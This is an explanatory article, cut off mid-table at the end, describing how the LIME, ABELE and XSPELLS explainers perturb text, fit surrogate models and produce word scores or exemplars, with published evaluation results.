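# LIME, ABELE and XSPELLS: how three local explainers perturb text, and what they get wrong

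## What a local explanation of a text classification is

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, or hateful or neutral. Many accurate classifiers are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and nobody can tell from their internals why they made a given decision. A local explanation is an attempt to explain one decision on one text, whereas a global explanation describes the classifier as a whole. LIME, ABELE and XSPELLS produce local explanations. They treat the classifier as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so in principle they work with any classifier.

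The running example is a short restaurant review. In *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024) compared several explainers on Yelp reviews. One of their black boxes was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sentence word by word. They trained it on 20,000 reviews, and it labelled about 95% of the test reviews correctly. It classified the review "the desserts were very bland." as "negative" with a confidence of 0.99.

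The classifier's output may not depend on "bland", the word most people would point to. If its training reviews mention desserts mostly in complaints, "desserts" alone might shift the output towards negative, and the label would be right for a poor reason.

### Word scores and example sentences

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin define explaining a prediction as presenting words or pictures that give a qualitative understanding of how the parts of the input relate to the output. They also require the explanation to match the classifier's behaviour near that input. This is a weaker requirement than matching it everywhere, since a word can matter a great deal across thousands of reviews but not at all in a particular review.

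An explanation of the desserts decision could be a score for each word, called an attribution. "Bland" might get a large score towards the negative class, while the other words get scores near zero. Explainers often display these scores by colouring the words, with stronger colours for higher scores.

A local explanation can also consist of other sentences. An exemplar is a variant of the input text that the black box puts in the same class, and a counter-exemplar is a variant that it puts in a different one. In the comparison by Cai and colleagues, XSPELLS produced the exemplar "the hashbrowns were bland." and ABELE the counter-exemplar "the desserts were very good." The label stayed the same when "desserts" was replaced with "hashbrowns" but changed when "bland" was replaced with "good", so a reader would suspect that the classification depends on "bland".

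Scores are quick to read and easy to rank. But giving each word one score assumes that the words' contributions add up, and the usual way of computing the scores ignores word order. Example sentences keep the order and grammar, but readers have to draw their own conclusions, and a few sentences can support more than one. For example, the hashbrowns sentence also lost the word "very", which may have mattered too.

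Some methods can also score outside words, meaning words that occur in the variants but not in the input text. In *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) ran their explainer, XPROA, on the desserts sentence and got "sausage" as one of the influential outside words. Their classifier labelled "the sausage were very good." as negative. The word occurred fewer than 20 times in the 20,000 training reviews, and more than four times as often in negative reviews as in positive ones. The classifier had apparently learned to treat "sausage" as a sign of a bad review, which scores for the input's own words, such as "desserts" or "bland", could not have revealed.

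### The procedure in four steps

LIME, ABELE and XSPELLS share one procedure, whichever form the explanation takes.

1. Make a set of synthetic variants of the input text. Each variant is a neighbour, and the set is the neighbourhood.
2. Run the black box on every neighbour and record its label or its confidence.
3. Fit a simple model, the surrogate, that predicts the black box's outputs on the neighbourhood. The surrogate is usually a linear regression or a decision tree, because people can inspect those.
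4. Read the explanation off the surrogate, or use the surrogate to pick sentences from the neighbourhood.

Suppose the black box's confidence in "negative" is 0.99 for the full sentence, 0.98 without "very", 0.97 without "desserts" and 0.40 without "bland". A linear surrogate adds a constant to the coefficients of the words that are present. It reproduces these four outputs only if the coefficients, which serve as the attributions, are 0.59 for "bland", 0.02 for "desserts" and 0.01 for "very". The coefficients of "the" and "were" can't be determined from these outputs because both words occur in all four texts.

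Real neighbourhoods contain hundreds or thousands of texts, and no linear formula will fit them all exactly. Some neighbours also lie further from the input text than others. LIME therefore gives close neighbours more weight in the fit. Write x for the input text, z for a neighbour, b for the black box, g for the surrogate and d(x, z) for the distance between the two texts. The fitting procedure then looks for the g that makes the following sum over all neighbours as small as possible:

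Σ exp(−d(x, z)² / σ²) · (b(z) − g(z))²

The first factor is the neighbour's weight, and the constant σ sets how fast that weight falls with distance. The second is the squared error of the surrogate on that neighbour. A neighbour at distance σ gets about 37% of the weight the input text itself would get, and one at distance 2σ gets about 2%. An explainer can also favour close neighbours by generating many more candidates than it needs and keeping only the nearest, as XSPELLS does.

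Locality is the requirement that neighbours stay close to the input text. It is needed because the surrogate is much too simple to imitate a neural network on all possible reviews, but may be able to imitate it on reviews similar to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that even then, there may be no faithful linear explanation if the black box is highly non-linear close to the input.

The second step makes the choice of neighbours decisive. The recorded outputs are the surrogate's only information about the black box, which returns a label for any string of words, sensible or not. If every neighbour of the desserts sentence still contained "bland", nearly all the labels might be negative, and the surrogate would have no contrast from which to compute a score for that word. If the neighbours were mostly about hotel rooms, the surrogate would describe how the classifier labels text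 about hotel rooms. Cai and colleagues say that the quality of the neighbourhood limits how good the explanation can be.

Researchers often report a surrogate's fidelity, the share of neighbours on which it agrees with the black box. But they usually measure it on neighbours that the explainer made, so a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still describe the black box's behaviour on texts that no customer would write.

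### Why a sentence is harder to vary than a row of numbers

For tabular data, the explainer's first step, generating neighbours of the input, is fairly easy. It can change the income on a loan application from 41,000 to 41,500, or replace the value of a category such as "profession" with another from the data. There is no comparably easy way to generate neighbours of a sentence.

Words are discrete, so a word such as "bland" cannot be changed by one per cent. The smallest possible change to a text is to delete, insert or replace a whole word, and replacing a single word can reverse the meaning.

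Words also depend on one another. "Very" strengthens the word that follows it, so deleting "bland" leaves "the desserts were very", which is not a sentence. A classifier trained on complete reviews will still label the fragment, but that label may not reflect how it behaves on real reviews. This is the main complaint against deleting words. Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021) proposed an alternative in *XPROAX*, but they still call deletion intuitive and acknowledge that it has proved effective.

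Finally, there is no agreed definition of a nearby text. In their 2024 paper, Cai and colleagues list this among the basic difficulties and settle for a working description of neighbours as texts with similar components and similar meanings. A text can meet one of these conditions without the other. "The desserts were very good" shares four of its five words with the input text but expresses the opposite opinion, while "The sweets had no taste" shares only "the" and expresses nearly the same opinion. Cosine similarity, a standard measure of word overlap, runs from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same words, and it gives the first text 0.8 and the second 0.2. A measure based on meaning might well reverse the order. The measure that an explainer's developer chooses therefore determines which texts count as local.

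### Encoding a sentence as numbers

ABELE and XSPELLS first turn the sentence into numbers instead of editing its words. They do this with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers (128 in the comparison by Cai and colleagues). The decoder turns a vector back into a text, one word at a time. Training adjusts both networks until the output text resembles the input. The vectors that the encoder can produce make up the latent space, and the explainer uses the whole autoencoder to generate text.

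Once the desserts sentence is a vector, the explainer can vary it much as it would vary a row in a table. It shifts some of the numbers slightly and passes the result to the decoder, which turns it into a new sentence. The decoder chooses the words, so the new sentence can contain words that the input text did not.

This helps only if nearby vectors decode to similar, readable sentences, which an ordinary autoencoder doesn't guarantee. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) used an ordinary autoencoder to encode "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal", then decoded points on the path between the two vectors. One point decoded to "horses are to buy any groceries."

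Two kinds of autoencoder matter for the explainers. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each text as a small region of the latent space instead of a single point and keeps these regions close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, which trains the decoder to produce plausible text from any likely point. A denoising adversarial autoencoder (DAAE) is trained to restore texts with random words missing, which pushes similar texts towards nearby vectors.

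Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019) developed the DAAE for text and made the case for it in *Educating Text Autoencoders*. They built five clearly separate clusters of 100 artificial "sentences", each a sequence of 50 zeros and ones. An adversarial autoencoder without the denoising task reproduced every sequence perfectly but mixed the five clusters together in the latent space. With the denoising task added, the clusters stayed separate.

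They also give a theoretical reason. Under their assumptions, which include an encoder powerful enough to learn any mapping, every one-to-one assignment of texts to vectors allows an equally good reconstruction. Ordinary training therefore doesn't favour an orderly assignment over a random one, but denoising does. One damaged sentence can come from several similar originals, so the decoder must give each of them some probability at the damaged sentence's vector. This harms reconstruction least when the originals' own vectors are close together.

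When trained on text, a VAE can also end up with a decoder that doesn't use the vector at all. This happened in most of Bowman and colleagues' training runs with a straightforward VAE, and they needed extra measures to prevent it. Even a VAE that avoids this tends to reproduce its input less exactly. That is a problem for an explainer, because if the decoder turns the desserts sentence into one about soup, the neighbourhood may form around the soup sentence. XSPELLS originally used a VAE, whereas Cai and colleagues used a DAAE for every generator-based method in their comparisons.

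### The three methods side by side

Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2020) designed XSPELLS for short texts. Their paper, *Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars*, presents it as a way to explain sentiment decisions, for instance on tweets. Its surrogate works on the encoded vectors, but a rule about the size of the 17th number in a vector means nothing to a reader, so XSPELLS shows sentences and frequent words instead of scores.

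Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) originally published ABELE for image classifiers, in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, and tested it on handwritten digits, items of clothing and small colour photographs. That version fits a decision tree to encoded images and shows the user example images and a map of the areas that mattered to the classification.

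Cai and colleagues adapted ABELE to text by putting its method of searching the latent space into their own competing framework, XPROA, and leaving the rest of XPROA unchanged. Text-ABELE therefore fits a linear regression to words, while the original fits a tree to vectors. Its results on text are evidence about the search procedure within XPROA, and only indirectly about Guidotti and colleagues' original method. The ABELE column below describes the text version.

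| | LIME | ABELE (text version) | XSPELLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it perturbs | the words of the input text | the encoded input text | the encoded input text |
| How | random deletion | genetic search | random sampling, keeping the closest vectors |
| Can new words appear? | no | yes | yes |
| Surrogate | linear regression on words, weighted by closeness | linear regression on words, weighted by closeness | decision tree on encoded vectors |
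| What the user sees | scores for words of the input text | scores for its words and for outside words; exemplars and counter-exemplars | exemplars and counter-exemplars; the most frequent words in each group |

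## LIME: deleting words at random

LIME makes neighbours only by deleting words from the input text. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method for both text and images, but many details of the text version are specified only in the Python library Ribeiro published. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) worked out mathematically which scores the library's default settings produce.

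### Drawing the neighbours

For the review "the desserts were very bland.", the library proceeds as follows.

1. It splits the text into words and lists the distinct ones. Here there are five: "the", "desserts", "were", "very" and "bland".
2. It draws a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. This is how many words it will remove.
3. It draws that many words from the list, again with equal chances.
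4. It deletes every occurrence of those words. If a review contained "very" three times, all three would go together.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has 5,000 texts, counting the unaltered review as the first.

Removing one word might give "the desserts were bland.", and removing three might give "desserts bland." Removing all five leaves only the full stop.

LIME only deletes words, and it chooses them without regard to meaning or grammar. It is just as likely to delete "bland" as "the", and each word is missing from 60% of the variants on average. About one variant in five still contains "very" but not "bland".

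Each of the five words is either present or absent, so LIME can generate only 2⁵ = 32 distinct texts, including the original, and any samples beyond these are repeats.

### Weighting them and fitting the line

LIME represents each neighbour as a row of ones and zeros, one for each distinct word, with a one where the word is still present. To weight the neighbours by closeness, it uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the neighbour's row and a row of ones. If s of the d distinct words are missing, the distance D and the weight are:

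D = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

weight = exp(−D² / 2ν²)

This is the weighting formula given earlier, with σ² = 2ν². The constant ν is called the bandwidth. The documentation of LIME lists a default width of 25, which corresponds to ν = 0.25 because the code multiplies distances by 100. For the desserts sentence, the defaults work out like this:

| Words removed | Different variants | Expected draws out of 5,000 | Weight of each draw | Share of the total weight |
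|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 46% |
| 2 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.34 | 17% |
| 4 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 4% |
| 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0003 | under 0.1% |

A fifth of the queries therefore go to an empty review that has almost no influence on the result.

A variant's weight depends only on the share of words removed, so "local" is a rather loose requirement for long texts. A variant of a hundred-word review with 50 words removed still gets a weight of 0.50. Roughly half the total weight goes to variants missing more than a quarter of the words.

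The surrogate is a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a small penalty on large coefficients. It minimises the weighted squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, with λ = 1 by default. Mardaoui and Garreau note that this penalty has little effect when there are thousands of neighbours and only a few dozen distinct words, so they leave it out of their analysis.

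Scoring every word of a long review would make the explanation hard to read, so Ribeiro and colleagues limited it to K words. They chose these with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refitted the surrogate on the chosen words. The library offers Lasso selection as an option, but by default it fits all the words first and keeps the ten with the largest coefficients. The desserts sentence has only five words, so the library keeps them all.

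### Tests on classifiers whose reasons are known

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on classifiers that people can read directly, so that they could check its explanations. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, and restricted each classifier to at most ten words for any one review. On average, LIME's ten-word explanations included more than 90% of the words the classifier used, for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews.

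This measure doesn't penalise an explanation for including irrelevant words, so it tests only whether LIME misses relevant ones. A simpler method, tested for comparison, removed the most influential word, then the next, until the label changed. It did much worse than LIME on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect. Suppose a tree labels a review negative if it contains either "bland" or "awful", and the review contains both. Deleting only one of them doesn't change the label, but LIME also produces variants that lack both, so it can detect that they matter.

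Another of their experiments used such scores to improve a classifier. They trained it to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of the held-out posts correctly. For one post, LIME's highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier labelled only 57.3% of web pages about the two subjects correctly. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning then marked words in LIME's explanations for removal, and classifiers retrained without those words did better on the web pages.

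All these classifiers ignored word order, as LIME does.

### What the scores converge to

LIME draws its variants at random, so its scores vary somewhat from run to run. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that they settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows. Write w for a variant's weight and b for the black box's confidence on it. Let kⱼ be 1 if the variant still contains word j and 0 if it doesn't. The limiting score of word j is then

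βⱼ = A · E[w b] + B · E[w kⱼ b] + C · Σ E[w kᵢ b],

where E is the average over LIME's random deletions and the sum runs over all the other words i. The constants A, B and C depend only on the number of distinct words and on ν.

The formula is easier to read when ν is so large that all variants count equally. In long texts, a word's score is then approximately proportional to the classifier's average confidence when LIME keeps that word minus the typical average when it keeps some other word. "Bland" gets a high score if the variants that contain it are more clearly negative than those with "the" or "desserts".

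The scores are also additive. If a black box computes the sum of two functions, LIME's explanation of the black box is the sum of its explanations of the two functions. This helps with random forests, because a forest's output is an average over many trees, so an analysis of single trees extends to the whole forest.

LIME gives reassuring results for simple decision trees. If the classifier returns 1 when a given word is present and 0 otherwise, that word scores 1 and every other word scores 0. If the classifier requires p words to be present together, each of them scores higher than the irrelevant words, but by less as p grows. With equal weights, the difference is 6/((p+1)(p+2)), which is 0.5 for two words and 0.3 for three.

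Mardaoui and Garreau also consider a tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". By the same formula, "food" scores about 0.7 more than an irrelevant word and the other two about 0.2 more. This ranking is sensible because "food" alone is enough to make the tree return 1.

They obtain a similar result for linear classifiers that work on TF-IDF values. The TF-IDF value of a word rises with its frequency in the text and falls with the number of documents that contain it. A linear classifier multiplies each word's value by a coefficient and adds up the products. LIME's score for a word is about 1.36 times that product, so LIME ranks the words correctly. The factor exceeds 1 because the classifier rescales the TF-IDF values of each text to a fixed total length, so when LIME deletes some words, the values of the remaining ones rise.

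The proof of convergence is little help in judging practical sample sizes, because the number of samples it requires grows with d⁹ · e^(10/ν²), and at the default bandwidth the exponential alone is about 10⁶⁹. Mardaoui and Garreau acknowledge that the guarantee becomes poor for long texts or small bandwidths. They therefore also ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 samples on a text with 35 distinct words and on another with 29, and the scores were close to the predicted values. Their analysis leaves out the selection of the top words, and they don't extend the results for trees and linear classifiers to neural networks.

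### A comparison with Anchors

In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) compared LIME with Anchors, a later method by LIME's developers, on simple classifiers of restaurant and film reviews. An anchor is a short list of words from the input text. The black box should give the same label to at least 95% of the variants that keep those words in place.

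When a classifier labelled a review positive if it contained "good", both methods picked out "good". The researchers then changed the rule so that a review was also positive if it contained both "not" and "bad". On a review with all three words, LIME gave "good" the highest score and "not" and "bad" lower, equal scores. Anchors returned only "good", the same explanation it gave for the first classifier.

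Anchors was also sensitive to repetition. Under a rule that required both "very" and "good", "very" dropped out of the anchor once the review contained it five times instead of four. Anchors removes each occurrence separately, so with five copies at least one nearly always remains. LIME removes all copies together, and repetition did not change its scores under this rule.

Lopardo and Garreau then measured how well each method identified the most important words of a logistic regression, where the correct ranking is known. They scored the overlap between the explainer's top words and the true top words from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets). LIME scored 0.96 on restaurant reviews, 0.95 on Yelp reviews and 0.94 on IMDB film reviews. Anchors scored 0.67, 0.29 and 0.22.

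The comparison favours LIME in one respect. An anchor is meant to be sufficient for the label, and Lopardo and Garreau themselves note that a sufficient set of words need not include the most important ones. The anchor's size also set the number of words compared for both methods. But LIME's own results are strong evidence that deleting words and fitting a linear model works on classifiers that add up word scores.

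### Variants nobody would write

The complaint about ungrammatical fragments applies to classifiers that use word order. Most variants of a long review are more garbled than "the desserts were very". The Python library ELI5 has its own version of LIME, and the tutorial for its *TextExplainer* tool prints a variant of a message about kidney stones that begins "As my kidney , isn' any can".

Developers of competing explainers, including Cai, Ntoutsi and their co-authors, make this objection most forcefully. The tests described above can't settle it, because they use classifiers that only check which words are present, and broken grammar doesn't affect those. Researchers have the same concern about tests of explanations. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built *EvalxNLP*, a framework for comparing explainers. They avoided some common measures that delete words completely, citing evidence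 that these give inaccurate results, and instead used versions that perturb the words only partly.

LIME gives more weight to variants with few deletions, which partly limits the influence of damaged text. But in a short text a single deletion can ruin a sentence, and in a long one heavily damaged variants keep much of their weight.

The library also has a setting that treats each occurrence of a word separately and replaces removed words with a placeholder, so the other words keep their positions. The documentation recommends it only for classifiers that use word order, including LSTMs and transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. LIME's default is therefore intended for simpler classifiers that ignore word order.

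For most classifiers, text with a made-up placeholder is just as unlike the training data as text with a missing word. A placeholder makes more sense for transformers such as BERT, which were trained to predict hidden words and have a special mask token for them. The ferret library, which compares explainers on transformers, uses masking by default in its version of LIME. Even so, a classifier later fine-tuned on complete reviews may not have been given masked text since its original training.

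A more basic defence is that the black box does return those outputs for the broken texts, and LIME summarises them correctly. That may be enough for someone who wants to know which words affect the network's output, but someone who wants to know how the network would have classified a slightly different review has reason to want realistic neighbours.

### Short texts have few variants

LIME's neighbourhood for the desserts sentence is very uniform because it has only 32 possible texts. The 32 outputs are still more than enough to fit the surrogate, which has only six numbers to estimate, one for each word and a constant. An explainer could query all 32 texts once and calculate the scores directly, without random sampling.

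Every text in the neighbourhood is a fragment of the same sentence, so LIME never tests how the classifier would respond to "tasteless" or "delicious" in place of "bland". Drawing 50,000 samples instead of 5,000 wouldn't help. This matters little to someone who only wants scores for the five words, but it rules out exemplars and counter-exemplars that read like real reviews.

Long texts have the opposite problem of too many variants. A text with twenty distinct words has more than a million, and 5,000 samples cover less than 0.5% of them. The scores therefore depend partly on which variants LIME happens to draw, and they can differ between runs.

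### Negation and the choice of bandwidth

The effects of words don't always add up as a linear surrogate assumes, and the clearest case is negation.

An invented classifier handles negation perfectly in the sentence "the food was not bad". Its confidence in "positive" is 1 if "not" and "bad" are both present, 0 if "bad" appears without "not", and 0.5 if "bad" is missing. Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives the scores LIME approaches for this classifier as the number of samples grows. At the default bandwidth, "not" gets 0.65, "bad" gets 0.15 and each of the other three words gets −0.04.

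The positive score for "bad" makes some sense, because adding "bad" raises the confidence from 0.5 to 1 when "not" is present. Without "not", however, adding it lowers the confidence from 0.5 to 0, and a single score can't express both effects. A reader might conclude that the classifier treats "bad" as a mildly favourable word.

The score also depends on the bandwidth. "Bad" would get 0.5 if only the variants with one deletion counted, but −0.05, the same as "the", if all variants counted equally. Heavily cut variants often lack "not", so the more weight they have, the more "bad" looks like an unfavourable word. The weights make no difference for a classifier that only adds up word scores, because the surrogate can fit every variant exactly.

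Mardaoui and Garreau observed such a change on a real text, where the word "came" got a negative score at ν ≈ 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose ν and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. ELI5's documentation also warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can lead to opposite explanations.

Users can get some warning of a poor fit from the surrogate's R², which LIME returns. R² is the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. In the "not bad" example it would be about 0.68, low enough to suggest that the surrogate is missing something, but it doesn't show what. ELI5's tool also scores pairs of neighbouring words by default, so "not bad" can get its own score. This helps with negation, though it adds more scores to estimate, and it doesn't help when the interacting words are far apart.

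### Properties other than words

A classifier may respond to a text's length, spelling or style as well as its words. LIME's surrogate has no input for these properties, so it either attributes their effects to words or leaves them out. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged the equivalent problem for images, where a list of image regions can't explain why a classifier calls photographs "retro" if it does so because of their sepia tone.

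ELI5's tutorial demonstrates this with an artificial classifier that assigns a message to the medical newsgroup if it contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters, and to the atheism newsgroup otherwise. The explanation correctly highlighted "medication" but didn't reveal the length rule. On newly generated variants, with closer ones weighted more heavily, the surrogate predicted the same class as the black box only 79% of the time, compared with 99% for an ordinary classifier in the same tutorial. Agreement rose to 100% when the developers gave the surrogate an extra input for odd or even length.

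The tutorial's second failure was harder to notice than the first. The classifier used sequences of four or five characters, so its predictions could depend on part of a word. Deleting whole words as usual produced a plausible explanation, and the surrogate matched the classifier 92% of the time. The developers knew the explanation was wrong only because they could inspect this classifier directly.

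Deleting characters instead of words is the obvious remedy, but it is slow. Agreement was only 56% with 5,000 variants. It reached 86% with 50,000, but explaining a single message then took longer than training the classifier.

The developers then tried variants with at most three characters replaced. Agreement was now 99.9%, but the surrogate predicted the classifier's confidence badly. The classifier still assigned nearly all the variants to the medical class, so a surrogate could score well by always predicting that class. High agreement can therefore mean that the variants were too similar to reveal anything.

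ELI5's tool differs from Ribeiro's library in several ways, including its use of logistic regression as the surrogate, so the exact figures don't apply to Ribeiro's library. The same cause applies to both, because both delete words and use a surrogate that counts words. Users therefore need some idea of what the classifier responds to before they choose how to vary the text.

### Results on transformer classifiers

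Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers much simpler than those in use today. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, January 2025) compares six explainers on five transformers, ranging from 14.5 million to 1.5 billion parameters, that classified the sentiment of film reviews and tweets.

One of the tests measured how well the explainers agreed with people. Three machine learning experts marked and ranked the important words in 100 texts from each dataset, and the researchers scored each explainer's agreement with the experts' rankings from 0 to 1. LIME scored highest in nine of the ten combinations of transformer and dataset. Its best score was 0.97, for the largest transformer on film reviews, where SHAP, which also perturbs the input to measure each word's effect, scored 0.66. The exception was a medium-sized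 version of BERT on tweets, where LIME scored 0.47 and two other methods did better.

These impressive numbers measure whether an explanation looks right to people, not whether the classifier used the highlighted words. If a classifier treats "sausage" as a sign of a bad review, a correct explanation should highlight it, but the experts would count that as a mistake.

Another test in the same study measured how clearly an explanation separates the evidence for one class from the evidence for another. LIME came first in only two of the ten combinations. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network's layers, came first in the other eight. LIME's scores were lowest on the largest transformer.

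Dhaini and colleagues obtained a different ranking in May 2025. They compared eight explainers, including Ribeiro's implementation of LIME, on a transformer trained to classify film reviews. LIME led in none of the three categories they discuss. DeepLIFT did best overall on faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects the classifier's behaviour. Integrated Gradients gave the simplest explanations, and SHAP agreed best with the words that people had marked as important.

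The two studies disagree even about which explainer is closest to human judgement. They used different transformers, annotations and ways of scoring agreement, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Dhaini and colleagues' results on faithfulness are more relevant to whether LIME explains the classifier correctly, but they come from one transformer and one dataset. DeepLIFT also needs access to the network's internal calculations, so it can't replace LIME when the classifier is a black box.

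## ABELE: a genetic search through encoded inputs

LIME's version for images obscures regions of a picture, which makes the input look unnatural, just as removing words from a review does. Guidotti and colleagues designed ABELE, short for "Adversarial Black box Explainer generating Latent Exemplars", to produce complete images instead. They combined an autoencoder with LORE, an explainer for tabular data that Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*.

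### Evolving a population of vectors

To explain why a black box classified a picture of a handwritten digit as a nine, ABELE first encodes the picture as a short vector. Guidotti and colleagues used vectors of 4 numbers for digits, 8 for clothing and 16 for colour photographs, because a space with many dimensions is difficult to search.

The encoder is part of an adversarial autoencoder, which has a third network called the discriminator. During training, the discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's vectors from random vectors drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, while the encoder learns to produce vectors that the discriminator can't distinguish from the random ones. If training succeeds, the two kinds of vector have similar distributions, so a random vector will usually decode to a plausible picture.

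ABELE could find neighbours by drawing vectors at random, but in their experiments Guidotti and colleagues used LORE's genetic algorithm. It starts with many identical copies of the input and then repeats four steps:

1. Score every vector with a fitness function.
2. Select the vectors with the highest scores.
3. Swap a stretch of numbers between some pairs of vectors (crossover). Crossing (0.7, 0.6) with (0.6, 0.5) could give (0.7, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6).
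4. Replace numbers in some vectors with random values (mutation).

Crossing two identical copies changes nothing, so mutation has to create the first differences. By default, LORE stops after ten generations. In its developers' tests on a set of credit applications, fitness had nearly levelled off by then.

The algorithm runs twice, once to find neighbours that the black box puts in the same class as the input and once to find neighbours in a different class. The surrogate therefore gets examples of both.

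### The fitness function

Write z for the encoded input, h for a candidate vector and d for the distance between them, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Let s be 1 if the black box gives the image decoded from h the same label as the input, and 0 otherwise. Let c be 1 if h is an exact copy of z, and 0 otherwise. The two fitness functions are

same-class fitness = s + (1 − d) − c

other-class fitness = (1 − s) + (1 − d) − c

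The first term rewards the right label and the second rewards closeness. The third takes away a point for copying the input.

The vectors below are invented and have only two numbers each. To keep the arithmetic simple, d is the average difference between the corresponding numbers.

| Vector | Label of the decoded image | d | Same-class fitness | Other-class fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the encoded input | nine | 0 | 1 | 0 |
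| (0.6, 0.5) | nine | 0.05 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| (0.7, 0.6) | four | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.85 |
| (0.9, 0.7) | four | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.70 |

In the other-class search, both fours score higher than the nines, and the closer four scores higher than the more distant one. Over the generations, the population should therefore gather just across the decision boundary, where the label changes in the latent space. A surrogate needs examples there to locate the boundary. Guidotti and colleagues illustrated this clustering for LORE with a two-feature random forest, where the genetic neighbourhood was denser near the boundary than one drawn uniformly at random.

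The same-class search gives its highest scores to vectors almost indistinguishable from the input, so it has no such pull towards the boundary. The vector (0.51, 0.5) would score 1.995, more than any same-class vector in the table, and an even smaller change would score higher.

### From a decision tree to pictures

After the search, ABELE discards every vector that the discriminator scores below 0.5. The discriminator receives only the vector, so it can't detect a bad picture decoded from an ordinary-looking vector. ABELE decodes the remaining vectors, labels the pictures with the black box, and fits a decision tree that predicts these labels from the vectors.

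The tree supplies two kinds of rule, as an example from the LORE paper shows. A bank's classifier refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The applicant's path through the tree gives the rule for the decision: if the age is at most 25, the job is clerk and the income is at most 900, refuse. Four other paths end in approval. The applicant fails one condition on two of them and two conditions on the other two. LORE keeps the paths with the fewest failed conditions as counterfactual rules, so the applicant learns that a higher income or a different job would have changed the tree's answer.

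ABELE's rules apply to numbers in the latent space, which a user can't interpret. It therefore draws new random vectors, keeps those that satisfy a rule and pass the discriminator, and decodes them. Vectors that satisfy the rule for the decision become exemplars, and those that satisfy a counterfactual rule become counter-exemplars. For one image of a nine, the exemplars included shapes that looked very much like a four but still had a loop closed at the top. The black box classified a counter-exemplar with a gap in the loop as a four.

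ABELE also produces a saliency map, an image that marks which areas matter. For each pixel, it takes the median difference between the input and the exemplars. Where the median is near zero, the exemplars match the input, and Guidotti and colleagues interpret these areas as ones that must stay the same to keep the label. Other areas can vary. This interpretation can mislead, because the background also has medians near zero. An autoencoder trained on digits rarely puts ink in the corners, so the corners will match whether or not the black box uses them.

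### Results on images

Guidotti and colleagues explained random forests and neural networks trained on the three kinds of image. They compared ABELE with LIME and with five methods from the DeepExplain package, which works only on neural networks.

ABELE's fidelity was compared only with LIME's. ABELE's tree agreed with the random forests more often than LIME's linear model did on all three image datasets. For neural networks, LIME was slightly ahead, though its fidelity varied more from image to image. Each explainer generates its own neighbours, so one surrogate's task may have been easier than the other's.

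To test relevance, researchers covered the pixels that a saliency map ranked lowest and counted how often the label stayed the same. ABELE did best on colour photographs, whatever the colour of the cover. On digits and clothing, it was among the best when the cover was white or grey. When the cover was black, it was average on clothing and did poorly on digits.

They also measured the ratio of the change in the saliency map to the change in the image, and took the largest ratio among nearby images. Low ratios are better. They called the result coherence when the nearby images were real ones with the same label, and stability when they were copies of the input with added noise. For neural networks, ABELE's average coherence ratios were 0.38 to 0.58, compared with 1.48 to 1.92 for LIME. A much simpler gradient-based method, called Saliency in DeepExplain, scored 0.39 to 0.47 and beat ABELE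 on clothing and photographs. The stability ratios were nearly the same. *Explaining Image Classifiers Generating Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars from Latent Representations* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020), a shorter paper on the work, leaves Saliency out of its table of these ratios.

Guidotti and colleagues attribute ABELE's stability to its autoencoder, because autoencoders can remove noise from images. But if the encoder filters out the noise, the map will hardly change, even if the noise affected the black box's confidence. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence that the map is right.

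No people took part in the evaluation, so the researchers tested the exemplars by using them as the only training examples for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example. With one to four exemplars, ABELE's exemplars gave better results than typical images chosen from the data by two standard methods, but one of those methods did better with more than four.

The researchers listed text among their plans for ABELE, but a later application, *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023), still used images.

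### The text version is a hybrid

XPROA, the explainer by Cai and colleagues, finds neighbours by starting from real reviews of the opposite class and moving step by step between their vectors and the input's. The text version of ABELE is XPROA with the genetic search in place of this procedure.

| | Original ABELE | Text version |
|---|---|---|
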